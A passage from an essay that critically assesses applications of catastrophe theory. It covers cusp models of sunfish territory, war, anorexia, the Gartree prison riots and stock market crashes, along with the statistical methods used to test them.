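If no gap appears, a cusp that follows the Maxwell rule is still possible, and only finer measurement can distinguish it from the steep curve. At x = 0.50, 0.505 and 0.51, the steep curve gives responses of 50%, 62% and 73%, values that a true jump would skip. But such a cusp no longer gives the dog model's most distinctive prediction, that the order of the emotions matters.

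Repeated testing may also change the animal. Stewart describes an experiment with the psychologist Peter Peregoy in which students looked at a series of drawings that changed gradually from a man's face to a kneeling woman. On the first pass they seemed to follow the delay rule, seeing the first figure for as long as they could. When the series ran backwards, they had learned to expect the change and switched slightly before the point given by the Maxwell rule.

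### Fish that start and stop fighting at different distances

Zeeman applied the same model to tropical fish with permanent nests on coral reefs. The control variables are the size of an invading fish and the distance from the nest, both of which a researcher can measure with a ruler. A fish that meets a larger rival far from its nest flees until it reaches its defence perimeter, where it turns and fights. A fish that meets the rival at its nest chases it as far as the attack perimeter and then returns. Zeeman predicted that the defence perimeter would be smaller than the attack perimeter, and that a larger invader could come closer to the nest before provoking a fight.

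He added that the model explains why, in mating pairs, the partner nearer the nest defends it more vigorously. This is weak support, because any model in which aggression declines with distance would also explain it. The prediction of two perimeters was riskier, and Colgan, Nowell and Stokes tested it in 1980 on pumpkinseed sunfish in Lake Opinicon, Ontario. According to Stewart, they staged attacks on the nests with a wooden dummy fish. The sunfish attacked when the dummy came within about 13 cm and stopped when it had withdrawn to about 18 cm.

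This was a real success, because Zeeman had made the prediction in advance and it held for a freshwater species he had not considered. A steep smooth curve with a single threshold would have made the two distances equal. The result also gave the researchers an idea about how nests are spaced. If each fish had only one perimeter, territories would eventually touch, and a fish looking for food could not move without starting a fight. Stewart explains that with two perimeters, the attack perimeter of one nest can meet the defence perimeter of the next. At the measured distances, the nests would be 31 cm apart, with a 5 cm strip between the two defence perimeters where other fish could pass without a fight.

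But the experiment is better evidence for hysteresis than for a cusp. A thermostat also has two thresholds, one for switching the heating on and one for switching it off, and its designer can explain them without a potential. Even within catastrophe theory, two folds along a single control variable, distance, would explain the fish's two perimeters. If there were a cusp, changing the other control variable, the invader's size, should shift the perimeters, draw them together and finally merge them. Beyond that point, the fish's behaviour should change smoothly with distance. Researchers could test this with dummies of many sizes, but Stewart reports only one pair of distances.

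### Threat, cost and war

Zeeman and the mathematician C. A. Isnard extended the model from animals to governments. The control variables are now the threat a nation faces and the cost of war, and the state variable is its policy, which ranges from full-scale attack through blockade, neutrality and appeasement to surrender. When both threat and cost are high, public opinion splits into "hawks", who want to attack, and "doves", who want to give in.

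This model is better founded than the dog model in that Zeeman proposed a mechanism that keeps the nation at a peak. The government continually adjusts its policy to gain public support, which is therefore the function it maximizes. A threatened nation may make one concession after another and then suddenly declare war, and a nation at war may escalate as costs rise and then suddenly surrender. Zeeman saw hysteresis in the delays before such decisions, and he placed negotiation and compromise in the inaccessible middle.

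The mechanism leads to the delay rule only if governments compare their present policy with small changes to it. A government that looked at every option and chose the most popular would follow the Maxwell rule, and its decisions would show no hysteresis. Delay alone does not show which rule a government follows, because parliaments and armies take time to act even when there is only one stable policy.

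Nations under threat sometimes negotiate, and compromise is harder to model. To allow for it, Zeeman replaced the cusp with the butterfly, which has two more control variables and can have a third stable state between the other two. One of the added variables strengthens the compromise and the other tends to destroy it. In his 1976 article, Zeeman explains how they change the graph but not what they represent in politics. Until someone identifies and measures them, the model fits a war, a surrender or a negotiated peace equally well.

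The mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler, who became the theory's best-known critics, chose this model as their main example. Sussmann described himself as a follower of Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk being refuted. He had already criticized applications in politics, sociology and economics in *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study* (1976). In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), Sussmann and Zahler argued that the catastrophes in such models are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". They found the hypotheses ambiguous or far-fetched, saw no deep mathematics in the models, and considered Thom's theorem uninformative for applications.

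The journal that published their paper, *Behavioral Science*, also published longer defences of the theory, by Oliva and Capdeville in 1980 and Guastello in 1981. Rosser traces the warning against throwing out the baby with the bathwater to Oliva and Capdeville. They were concerned with the theory as a whole, and Stewart's reply is more useful on this particular point. He noted that Ohm's law also restates the measurements on one piece of wire. The law is valuable because it applies to other wires and introduces a new quantity, resistance, which physicists can compare between materials. Similarly, a researcher who has recognized a hysteresis loop can ask how its size varies between species.

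Stewart's reply works for the sunfish, whose loop is 5 cm wide. It is much weaker for the war model, because nobody had a scale for threat or a measured loop to compare between nations. Sussmann and Zahler still went too far if they meant that the war model has no content beyond the jumps. The model also implies that a nation's history affects its policy, and the cusp version implies that compromise is unstable when threat and cost are both high. Those claims could be false, but the model provided no way to test them.

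A later attempt to describe actual wars had the same difficulty. In a paper in the same volume as Stewart's, Robert Holt of the University of Minnesota reported that he and his colleagues had tried to describe both world wars with the butterfly. The First World War began and ended suddenly, and the Second more smoothly. Historians blame the first partly on an arms race and rigid alliances, and the second partly on the absence of rearmament and alliances among Germany's opponents. Holt thought that fitting one shape to both wars would be a step towards a single theory of war. Such a fit could equally mean that the butterfly, with four adjustable variables, rules out very little.

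### Anorexia and the claim of a cure

Zeeman's most ambitious model of this type, and the one with the most serious practical purpose, was of anorexia nervosa. He developed it with J. Hevesi, a British psychotherapist who treated the disorder with trances. In Zeeman's account, the patient at first fasts constantly. After about two years she usually enters a second phase, in which she alternates between fasting and uncontrolled eating and cannot eat normally. This two-way split suggested a cusp catastrophe, or a butterfly catastrophe if the model was to include the hoped-for return to normal eating.

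The state variable runs from gorging through normal eating to fasting. The model has four control variables:

| control variable | role in the butterfly | effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| hunger | normal factor | drives the daily cycle of eating and fasting |
| abnormal attitudes to food | splitting factor | moves gorging and fasting further apart |
| loss of self-control | bias factor | shifts the cusp sideways, so that hunger triggers gorging |
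| reassurance | butterfly factor | creates a third stable state between the two extremes |

In the first phase, the patient's hunger varies but never enough to end her fasting. As she loses control, the cusp shifts until the same daily hunger carries her over its edge, and she begins to jump back and forth. Hevesi used the trance to reassure her, which in the model opens the middle state. Zeeman wrote that patients' abnormal attitudes usually collapsed after about two weeks, around the seventh session, and that some spoke of a "moment of rebirth".

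His only evidence for the cure was a sentence saying that, in a recent survey of 1,000 anorexic patients, Hevesi's were the only ones who said they had been completely cured. He did not say how many of the thousand were Hevesi's patients, who had selected them, how many had abandoned the treatment or how long the others had stayed well. The number of patients matters because if five out of five recovered, a true recovery rate as low as 55% would still produce that result one time in twenty. With fifty out of fifty, the corresponding rate is 94%. A patient might also say she was cured without having regained weight or stopped gorging.

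A proper trial would have assigned patients at random to trance therapy or to another treatment that took as much of a therapist's time. Each patient's weight and eating would have been recorded by assessors who did not know which treatment she had received, and the researchers would have followed everyone for at least a year, including those who dropped out. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many patients would have recovered anyway, or recovered because a sympathetic person spent many hours with them.

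A successful trial would have supported the therapy but not the butterfly model, because reassurance might help a patient without creating a third stable state in her brain. To test the model, Zeeman and Hevesi would have had to measure the control variables and predict at what values a patient would begin to gorge and when she would recover. Zeeman suggested measuring loss of self-control by loss of weight, but weight also depends on the fasting and gorging that the model is meant to explain. He also acknowledged that he had left out a fifth control variable, drowsiness, though Thom's list of seven catastrophes allows at most four.

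Zeeman did see one benefit that didn't depend on a cure. Patients spoke of "letting go", of a monster inside them that devoured food, and of a "knockout" of exhaustion and disgust that ended the gorging. He used these descriptions as names for particular jumps on the surface of the butterfly, and thought they made sense there for the first time. A therapist might well find this picture helpful when listening to a patient, but it drew on the same descriptions it was supposed to explain.

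Another medical model described by Stewart came closer to a test. After surgeons remove part of an overactive thyroid gland, about one patient in three shows signs of too little thyroid hormone, because the pituitary gland no longer responds to a signal from the brain. Fritz Seif, at the University of Tübingen, analysed 422 measurements of this response and found two peaks at some hormone levels but only one at others. He too inferred a cusp from the split, but his control variables were hormone concentrations, which a laboratory can measure. The cusp also suggested injecting the pituitary's own hormone, thyrotropin, until the response jumps to its normal state, and then stopping, because hysteresis should keep it there. Stewart writes that this worked, but he does not say how many patients received the injections or how similar patients fared without them.

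## Riots at Gartree prison, and how a cusp can be tested against data

Zeeman and four co-authors looked for something in prison life that could be measured, as hormone levels could in Seif's work. Gartree, then a high-security prison in Leicestershire, had a series of disturbances in 1972, and they thought its routine records might show the mood beforehand.

Their work first appeared as *A model for prison disturbances* (Zeeman, 1975), a 20-page report from the prison service's Directorate of Psychological Services. A five-page conference version, *Prison disturbances*, came out in 1976. The *British Journal of Mathematical and Statistical Psychology* published the main paper, by Hall, Harrison and colleagues (1976), in May of that year.

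### Five records and a surface

The state variable was disorder in the prison. The two control variables, "tension" and "alienation", were sums of ordinary prison records:

| control variable | records added together | role in the cusp |
|---|---|---|
| tension | sickness, applications to the governor, welfare visits | normal factor |
| alienation | punishment, segregation | splitting factor |

The choice makes some sense. Prisoners under strain may report sick more often, ask to see the governor or turn to the welfare staff, and a prison that punishes and isolates many of its inmates probably has poor relations between inmates and staff. In the model, disorder rises and falls smoothly with tension when alienation is low. When alienation is high, the prison stays quiet as tension rises, then suddenly erupts, and order returns only after tension has fallen well below the level where the trouble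 began. The paper plotted Gartree's 1972 records on these two axes, positioned a cusp among them, and offered the result as an explanation of the year's disturbances.

In the model, if punishment raises alienation, a crackdown after a riot moves the two edges of the cusp further apart, so tension has to fall further before calm returns. A governor who reduced alienation could in principle remove the jump between calm and riot.

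This was a clear advance on the war model, because anyone with access to the files could recalculate the totals used for tension and alienation at Gartree. But recalculating the totals could not show whether they actually measured either one.

### What the sums leave out

A flu outbreak raises the sickness figure without making anyone more rebellious. A new welfare officer whom prisoners trust may attract more visits while reducing tension. Adding the records together hides these differences and requires deciding how much weight to give each record.

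Thom's theorem does not determine how to weight punishments and segregation in a measure of alienation. Suppose one week has 10 punishments and 2 prisoners in segregation, and another has 4 punishments and 7 prisoners in segregation. The sums are 12 and 11, so the first week appears more alienated. If segregation counts double because it is the harsher experience, the totals become 14 and 18, and the order reverses.

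The alienation index has a worse problem because prisons punish and segregate people in response to disorder. A riot on Monday can fill the segregation cells by Wednesday. If an analyst then treats that week's records as a cause of the riot, the splitting factor partly measures the outcome. Using only records from before each disturbance can reduce this problem, although an earlier, smaller incident may have raised those figures too.

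The positioning of the cusp gave the modellers still more freedom. For illustration, suppose that a riot breaks out when the tension index T is 70 and the alienation index is 40. To use the standard cusp, the modeller has to convert both indices into the control variables a and b. Let b = (alienation − 10)/10, which makes b equal to 3, and let a = (T − T₀)/k. With b at 3, the upward jump comes at a = 2 and the downward jump at a = −2. The modeller can choose T₀ and k in many ways that put the riot exactly on the edge:

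| T₀ | k | tension at which the riot starts | tension at which calm returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 70 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 30 | 20 | 70 | −10, so never |

All three cusps fit the riot perfectly, but each implies that the governor should expect something completely different next. The riot itself gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Critics of the theory called this spurious quantization, meaning that a modeller puts numbers on variables that have no justified scale or measurement. The stiffness of a column's spring can be measured independently, but the conversion from prison records to a and b had no independent basis, which is a different problem from the numbers being rough. The modellers drew the surface after the events and did not show that a simpler model would have done worse.

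Stewart replied to general complaints about measurement by pointing out that catastrophe models make it no harder than other models do. Physicists also took a long time to learn how to measure heat and temperature. He has a point, since a linear regression on "tension" would have the same influenza problem, and economists combine unlike goods into a single price index every month. An index is spurious when the conclusion depends on arbitrary choices in how it was built, which one can check by trying other reasonable weights. But a cusp is more sensitive to such choices than a straight line, because its most interesting predictions concern exactly where a stable state vanishes.

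As Stewart warned, smoothing the data may also conceal a response with more than one value. If a prison spends two weeks of a month in uproar and two in calm, the monthly average shows moderate disorder, which should hardly ever occur under the cusp model.

### The next riot

When a surface has been drawn after the events, a good way to test it is to keep it unchanged and see whether it fits later events. Stewart saw little value in "a theory that explains only the data around which it was built".

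Another riot at Gartree in 1978 offered a chance to test the 1972 cusp against new data. Wheatley (1981), a prison governor writing in the *Prison Service Journal*, listed the riot and remarked on how little open analysis there was of why riots happen. Keeping the 1972 weights and cusp fixed, a researcher could have used records from the months before the riot to calculate whether the prison was close to an edge of the cusp. It would have been just as important to do the same calculation for prisons that did not riot.

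Scoring such forecasts takes care because riots are rare. If a prison has serious trouble in 4 weeks out of 52, someone who forecasts "no riot" every week is right 92% of the time. A useful model has to identify the bad weeks without also flagging many good ones. Even weekly figures give only 52 readings a year, and these are not independent, since a tense week usually follows another tense week.

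### Cobb's density

The original cusp model predicts one or two stable states but includes no probabilities. A real prison will never match a predicted state exactly, so a statistician needs to know how much scatter the model allows before testing it against data.

The statistician Loren Cobb published a solution in 1978. Suppose that the state x slides down the slope of the potential V while random disturbances of constant strength keep knocking it about. In suitable units, the sliding carries probability along at a rate −V′(x)p(x), where p(x) is the density, the relative frequency of each state. The disturbances spread probability from crowded states to emptier ones at a rate −p′(x). If the control variables stay put for long enough, the two flows cancel:

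−V′(x)p(x) − p′(x) = 0

The solution is p(x) ∝ exp(−V(x)). Statisticians usually write α and β for the normal and splitting factors a and b, so for the cusp this becomes

p(x) ∝ exp(αx + βx²/2 − x⁴/4)

Every minimum of the potential is now a peak of the density, and every hump is a trough. There are two peaks when

27α² < 4β³

which is the region between the two branches of the bifurcation set. Cobb's derivation thus gives conditions under which a graph of likelihoods can stand in for a potential, as the dog model assumed.

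Take β = 3 and α = 0. The peaks are at x = ±√3, where the exponent is 3 × 3/2 − 9/4 = 2.25, and the trough is at zero, where the exponent is 0. The peaks are therefore e^2.25, or about 9.5, times as high as the trough. For other values of β, still with α = 0, the ratio is e^(β²/4):

| β | peaks at | height of peaks relative to trough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.71 | 1.06 |
| 1 | ±1 | 1.28 |
| 2 | ±1.41 | 2.7 |
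| 3 | ±1.73 | 9.5 |

A system can satisfy the condition for two peaks and still look as if it had only one. At β = 0.5, the peaks rise only 6% above the trough, too small a difference to detect in a sample of 52 weeks. Two peaks are also hard to see when the cusp is lopsided. With β = 3 and α = 1, the system still has two stable states, but the upper peak is about 31 times as high as the lower one, which is only about twice as high as the trough.

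The assumption of constant disturbances matters because, as the two observers of the dog found, a change of scale can create or destroy peaks. In 2005, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the density by the strength of the disturbances at each state. If a new scale stretches some region to twice its length, it halves the density there and doubles the disturbances, so the product stays the same. But the method requires knowing how strong the disturbances are at each state, which takes repeated measurements of the same system over time.

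### Which models the cusp has to beat

A cusp with enough adjustable constants will fit almost any set of data points fairly well, so it is more informative to compare its fit with that of other models. The most obvious alternative is a straight line, followed by a logistic curve, the S-shape from the steep-curve example.

With two measured predictors, such as tension and alienation, the usual cusp model makes α and β each a linear function of both predictors. That takes six constants, and converting the measured outcome into x takes two more. A straight-line model needs four: an intercept, two slopes and the size of the scatter. A logistic curve needs six if its lower and upper levels are adjustable.

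Extra constants always improve the fit to the data in hand, even if they only describe accidents. Statisticians therefore charge for them. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of constants, n the number of observations and L the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model assigns to the data. The model with the lowest BIC wins. With 52 observations, the cusp's four extra constants mean that it must make the data at least 52², or about 2,700, times as likely as the straight line does. Against the logistic curve, with two extra constants, it needs a factor of 52. Another common criterion, Akaike's, is more lenient and would ask for factors of about 55 and 7.

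None of this corrects for decisions the researcher made earlier. Someone who tried several definitions of alienation and reported the best one had more freedom to fit the data than k reflects.

Familiar measures of fit can also mislead in the other direction. Stewart's example was seven points on a semicircle, with x running from −5 to 5 and y = √(25 − x²). Their correlation is zero, although x completely determines y. A cusp causes a similar difficulty because the average is a bad guess when there are two peaks. At β = 3 and α = 0, the average state is zero, which is the least likely state between the peaks. A regression that predicts the average can therefore have smaller overall errors than a model that puts both peaks in the right place but sometimes predicts the wrong one. Comparing the likelihoods of the two models instead of their errors avoids this problem.

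Comparing the cusp only with straight lines and logistic curves is a fairly weak test, though. Both usually come with bell-shaped scatter around a single value, so any real split in the data favours the cusp. A harder test is to compare it with a mixture of two kinds of individual, like the bold and timid dogs, which can also produce a split. In a prison, one wing might hold organised, angry men and another men who want a quiet life. A study that omits this comparison can find a split, but it can't show that a cusp explains the split better than a mixture does.

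### Why a snapshot cannot show hysteresis

Even if the cusp fits data from a single occasion better than the mixture does, the better fit does not establish hysteresis. Hysteresis concerns the path of a single system, and a survey that measures 1,000 people once records no jumps. It shows how many people are in each state at each setting of the controls, and Cobb's density describes those proportions without using each person's earlier state.

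The density assumes that enough time has passed for the system's starting state to stop mattering. With β = 3 and α = 0, a standard approximation by the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives an average wait of about 14 units of time before random disturbances carry the system over the hump. After a small push, the system returns to the bottom of its trough in a fraction of one unit. If a researcher moves the controls back and forth within a few units, the system will mostly follow the delay rule and trace a clear loop. If the movement takes hundreds of units, the system will switch sides many times along the way, and the loop will nearly disappear.

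The two sorts of evidence therefore come from different experiments. Observing one system for a long time at fixed controls, or many similar systems at one moment, can show the peaks. Moving the controls up and down and recording each jump can show the loop. The sunfish study used the second method, so it didn't need a probability density. The Gartree data from 1972 followed a single system through time, which suits a test for hysteresis, but a prison with only a few outbreaks a year provides very few jumps to measure.

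Random disturbances also weaken the test. *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences* (Cernevicius, 2022) explains that a large enough disturbance can move a system to the other stable state before its current one disappears. A riot that starts well inside the cusp therefore does not refute the model. Unless the model specifies how strong the disturbances are, researchers can use them to explain away every early riot.

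### Programs that fit a cusp

Johnson and Lacher, who edited a review of the subject funded by the US Office of Naval Research, concluded in 1983 that practically nothing had been done on the statistics of elementary catastrophes. They recommended funding applied projects only if the applicants named their variables, argued that the model was plausible, and explained which variables they could measure and how. They also warned against proposals to solve major problems with relatively little effort. Stewart was more hopeful and thought Cobb's methods were already good enough for suitable cases, though they covered only catastrophes with one state variable.

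In 1987 Terence Oliva, who had defended the theory in *Behavioral Science*, and his colleagues published GEMCAT, a program that fits catastrophes to several measurements at once. A user might supply five indicators of tension, four of alienation and three of disorder, and the program finds the weights. It does so by making the data satisfy the equilibrium equation as nearly as possible, so for the cusp it minimises the sum of

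(x³ − βx − α)²

over all observations. This goes some way towards answering the complaint about arbitrary indices, since the data now choose the weights.

The equation holds on the unstable middle part of the surface as well as on the stable parts. If every observation sits at x = 0 while α = 0 and β = 3, the sum of squares is zero, a perfect score, even though a system that follows the cusp should almost never rest there. Cobb's density would penalise these data heavily. The weights also need an outside constraint, because setting them all to zero would give a perfect score too.

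Stephen Guastello, a psychologist and another early defender of the theory, objected instead that GEMCAT can generate so many models that some will fit by accident. For example, if each of Gartree's five records can go into the tension index, the alienation index or neither, and each index needs at least one record, there are 180 possible pairs of indices before anyone adjusts the weights. Even if none of these pairs had any connection with riots, nine would be expected to pass a test with the usual 5% error rate.

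Guastello preferred to measure people or groups twice, rather than once, and to regress the change in their state on a polynomial that includes the cube of the starting state. But this method can suggest a cusp where there is none. Suppose the two measurements are unrelated and both follow the same bell curve. Those who started high will tend to fall and those who started low will tend to rise, and the cubic term alone will account for 30% of the variation in the change. Like Cobb's method, the regression has to be compared with other models, at the very least a linear model of the same change.

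The most convenient current tool is probably the *cusp* package for the statistical language R, which Raoul Grasman, Han van der Maas and Wagenmakers described in 2009. It fits Cobb's density with α and β as functions of measured predictors, and it can compare its fit with those of a linear and a logistic model on the same data. Economists have fitted the same density to stock returns.

Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe Models and the Expansion Method*, similarly recommended replacing the constants of a cusp model with functions of measured variables, and he estimated a cusp model of economic growth this way. He thought many scholars had turned against catastrophe theory because its early applications were too simple and were not designed for statistical testing.

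### Attitudes, and a cusp with a mechanism

Van der Maas and his colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have applied these methods mainly to attitudes. In their model, the information a person receives is the normal factor and involvement in the issue is the splitting factor. The model predicts that people who care little about an issue will drift gradually with the evidence, while those who care a great deal will hold a firm view for or against, resist contrary evidence for a long time, and then possibly switch.

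A 2003 study reported evidence for a cusp in survey answers. Surveys are a more convincing setting than a prison because they can reach many people, and the model specifically predicts that opinions will split among people involved in an issue and cluster in the middle among the indifferent. But the answers recorded opinions at a single point in time. Involved people may have joined opposing camps long ago, and a mixture of two such camps would look much the same as a cusp.

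More recently van der Maas, Jonas Dalege and Lourens Waldorp derived the cusp instead of assuming it. They treated an attitude as a network of linked beliefs and feelings, each of which is either for or against, and borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. Let x be the average of all the beliefs, from −1 to 1. Each belief tends to agree with the others and with outside information h, and the more attention A the person pays to the issue, the stronger this tendency. In the simplest version, where every belief influences every other equally, the attitude settles where

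x = tanh(A(x + h))

For small x, this is approximately

x³ − 3(A − 1)x − 3Ah = 0

which is the equilibrium equation of a cusp with β = 3(A − 1) and α = 3Ah. With no outside information and A below 1, the only stable attitude is neutral. At A = 1.5 there are two, at about 0.86 and −0.86.

The roles of the two control variables now follow from an assumption about how beliefs affect one another, so researchers don't have to choose them after seeing the data. They can also test that assumption directly, for example by changing one belief and checking whether the others move. Measuring A is still difficult, because a questionnaire about involvement doesn't show which score corresponds to A = 1. To find the loop, researchers would have to give the same people increasingly favourable and then increasingly unfavourable information, and show that the gap between their switching points widens with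 attention.

Few researchers have taken their models that far. In 1983 Stewart admitted that most models in the social sciences were still speculative and that the number of papers with proper tests was "not large". He gave three examples of models that had been through experiment and evaluation, from thyroid disease, fish and visual perception. Gartree was not among them, though he did not claim the list was complete. Almost forty years later, Cernevicius, then a psychology student at the University of Groningen, examined published applications of the statistical version and judged its use in the social sciences "a difficult, niche case" because current methods were limited and the models were difficult to use correctly.

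A student thesis is modest evidence, but the difficulty also appears in the thesis itself. It prints the condition for two stable states backwards, with 27α² greater than 4β³ when it should be less. Its own example, in which β is 0.5 and the jumps come at α of about ±0.13, agrees with the correct condition.

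## Stock market crashes: a criticised model that was partly vindicated

Stock exchanges record prices every trading day, so they offer far more data for testing a cusp than a prison with a few riots a year. Zeeman published his model of crashes in 1974, in *On the unstable behaviour of stock exchanges*. Critics objected mainly to the traders it described. Economists later accepted that such traders exist, but the evidence for the cusp itself is much weaker.

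### Fundamentalists and chartists

Zeeman divided traders into two groups. Fundamentalists estimate what a share is worth from facts such as the company's prospects, then buy when the price is below that value and sell when it is above. Chartists follow the trend, buying when prices rise and selling when they fall.

The state variable, J, is the rate at which a share index rises or falls. The normal factor, F, is the fundamentalists' excess demand, or how much more stock they want to buy than to sell. The splitting factor, C, is the weight of the chartists. Zeeman found C harder to identify, and suggested in 1976 that it might be related to how much stock speculators hold compared with long-term investors.

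When there are few chartists, J changes smoothly with F. When there are many, the same F allows two stable states, a rising "bull" market and a falling "bear" market, and a crash is a jump from bull to bear. The model uses the rate of change of a price instead of its level, which Rosser notes is unusual in economics. A market in the model can therefore be in equilibrium while its index climbs 1% every week.

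### From boom to crash and back

In this model, the state also affects the control variables. Rising prices attract chartists and falling prices drive them away. Fundamentalists leave after a large rise, even if the index may rise further, and return after a fall. These responses are slow. *Can a stochastic cusp catastrophe model explain stock market crashes?* (Barunik and Vosvrda, 2009) says that J reacts immediately to a change in speculative money, but a large change in J may take weeks or months to alter F, because fundamentalists do research before they trade.

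The cusp equation x³ − bx − a = 0 can illustrate one cycle, with x standing for J, a for F and b for C, scaled so that b is negative when there are few chartists.

| stage | a | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet market | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| fundamentalists buy | 1 | −1 | 0.68 |
| rising prices attract chartists | 1 | 3 | 1.88 |
| fundamentalists sell | −2 | 3 | 1, then −2 |
| chartists leave | −2 | −1 | −1 |
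| low prices bring fundamentalists back | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The crash comes when the fundamentalists' selling lowers a to −2, where the rising state vanishes. The chartists then leave, and with b at −1 there is only one stable state, so the market recovers gradually. This is how Zeeman explained why there is no "upward crash" from a bear market to a bull market. If the chartists stayed and b remained at 3, the index would keep falling until a reached 2, and x would then jump from −1 to 2.

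The slow recovery therefore depends on chartists leaving before fundamentalists return, an order that Zeeman had to assume separately from the cusp. A system that always moves downhill on a fixed potential can't return to where it started, so the potential describes only the quick changes in J while F and C are nearly constant.

The model also implies that more speculation makes a crash more severe. If b is 12 instead of 3, x drops from 2 to −4 instead of from 1 to −2, but the crash doesn't begin until a falls to −16. If chartists affect only b, and the market follows the delay rule, having more of them makes a crash larger but also harder to start.

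The crash of October 1987 does not fit this cycle very well. In the table, the index is still rising when the crash begins, but the US market peaked in August and declined gradually before it plunged on 19 October. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger found a similar "period of distress" in many earlier bubbles. In 1997 Rosser extended Zeeman's model to a butterfly catastrophe to allow for such periods, which added two more control variables to measure. The crash also did not begin a long bear market. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, rose by 9% two days later and ended the year higher than it had started.

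### Were the chartists too irrational?

Zahler and Sussmann criticised the model in *Nature* in 1977. According to Rosser, they called it "unscientific" because the chartists would not have rational expectations. People with rational expectations make good use of the information they have and do not keep making the same mistake. If all traders did this, share prices would already reflect everything in the price charts, so traders would gain nothing by studying them.

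This objection showed that Zeeman's model conflicted with a popular economic theory, but whether traders chase trends is a question of fact. Rosser thinks the objection looks "quite ridiculous" in retrospect, and attributes it to financial economists' particular fondness in 1977 for models in which all traders were rational and alike. In his 1986 presidential address to the American Finance Association, Fischer Black suggested that there might be "noise traders", who trade on what they mistake for information. The idea became much more respectable after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones average fell by 22% in a day.

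The economist Roy Weintraub made a more technical objection in *Critique and comment. Zeeman's unstable stock exchange* (1983). He showed that Zeeman's analysis was equivalent to a standard economic model in which price movements amplify themselves, and argued that the catastrophe followed from an implicit assumption of irrational behaviour. According to Rosser, Weintraub concluded that the chartists' demand curves must slope upwards, meaning that they want more of a share as its price rises. Weintraub cited George Stigler's 1948 argument that nobody had ever found a real good with such a demand curve. He also saw "no evidence whatsoever" that traders expect tomorrow's price to depend on past prices.

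Rosser replied that a rising price shifts a chartist's whole demand curve outwards. Suppose a chartist wants one share for every dollar by which the price she expects exceeds the current price. At a price of $100 and an expected price of $110, she wants 10 shares. The price then rises to $105, which leads her to expect $120, so she wants 15. If the price rose further to $110 and she still expected $120, she would want only 10. Each of her demand curves slopes downwards, but she buys more when a rising price raises her expected price by even more.

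This answers the point about demand curves. Weintraub's last claim was weak too, since prices can look random even when chartists help to set them. A survey, *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, describes a model with both kinds of trader in which the exchange rate moves chaotically and is hard to distinguish from a random walk. But Weintraub's first point still holds. Self-amplifying price movements cause the instability in Zeeman's model, and economists could study them without catastrophe theory.

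### Instability without a cusp

Economists did just that. The same survey found only a few models of chartists and fundamentalists from the 1970s and 1980s, including Zeeman's, but a great variety from the early 1990s on. It describes the existence of both groups in real markets as "too obvious to be neglected". Rosser concludes that Zeeman's model has regained respectability because its central insight, that a market's stability depends on the balance between the two groups, was right. He adds that the newer models generally don't use catastrophe theory.

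A simple example shows how chartists can destabilise a market without creating a cusp. Suppose that J settles where it equals the total demand of both groups, and that the chartists' demand is C times J:

J = F + CJ, so J = F/(1 − C)

Chartists double the effect of the fundamentalists' demand on J at C = 0.5 and multiply it by ten at C = 0.9. Above the threshold of C = 1, any rise creates more than enough demand to sustain itself, so J grows without limit instead of settling at a second stable state.

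Now suppose that the chartists' demand levels off when the trend is steep, perhaps because they run out of money. If it is C tanh(J), then for small J the equilibrium equation is approximately

J³ − 3(1 − 1/C)J − 3F/C = 0

which is a cusp with b = 3(1 − 1/C) and a = 3F/C. With C at 2 and F at zero, the market has two stable states, in which J is about 1.92 and −1.92. So the shape of the surface depends on what chartists do when prices move very fast. Zeeman had no data on this. He thought the terms "bull market" and "bear market" suggested "an obvious bimodality", but people would need words for rising and falling markets even if most days fell somewhere between the two.

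The model in *On the limits of informationally efficient stock markets* (2024) also has thresholds that do not come from a cusp. Let m be the chartists' impact on the market and f the fundamentalists' impact. When m is greater than 1, the price diverges. When m is below 1 and f is below 2(1 − m), the price settles, though typically not at the fundamental value. When f is between 2(1 − m) and 2(1 + m), the price may either settle or keep fluctuating on its own. If m is 0.3, for example, these fluctuations become possible once f exceeds 1.4. Fundamentalists can therefore also destabilise the market if they react strongly enough, whereas in Zeeman's model only chartists create instability.

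### The crashes of 1987 and 2001

Thirty-five years after Zeeman's paper, Barunik and Vosvrda used Cobb's density to fit a cusp to daily S&P 500 returns from two periods. The first, 1987–88, included Black Monday, 19 October 1987, when the index fell 20.5%. The second, 2001–02, included the market's reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The largest one-day fall in that period was 4.9%.

To represent the fundamentalists, they used the trading volume in rising shares divided by the volume in falling shares. For the chartists, they used the ratio of put options to call options traded on a related index. A put gains value when the index falls and a call when it rises, and speculators use both. They fitted 16 versions of the cusp, which differed in whether each measure could affect the normal factor, the splitting factor, both or neither. Their results on the Bayesian information criterion,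 where lower is better, include these:

| model | 1987–88 | 2001–02 |
|---|---|---|
| straight line | 1350 | 1547 |
| logistic curve | 850 | 519 |
| cusp with Zeeman's roles for the two groups | 663 | 672 |
| best of the 16 cusps | 659 | 641 |

The cusp model clearly fit the data better for the first period, and the logistic curve fit better for the second. Barunik and Vosvrda concluded that forces inside the market caused the 1987 crash and that outside forces caused the 2001 crash.

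The 1987–88 result is better evidence for some sort of cusp than for Zeeman's. The put/call ratio, the measure of speculation, contributed almost nothing, since leaving it out only worsens the score from 663 to 664. Nearly all the improvement came from the volume ratio, which is a doubtful control variable because most trading is bound to be in falling shares on a day when the index falls by 20%. The ratio therefore partly measures the crash it is supposed to explain. Gartree's segregation figures had the same defect.

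The fitted constants do not distinguish Black Monday from ordinary days either. In the version with Zeeman's roles, the splitting factor was about 5 on an average day in 1987–88, which put the market well inside the cusp, where it had two stable states. In 2001–02 the splitting factor averaged about −3.4, so no jumps were possible.

### Allowing for changes in volatility

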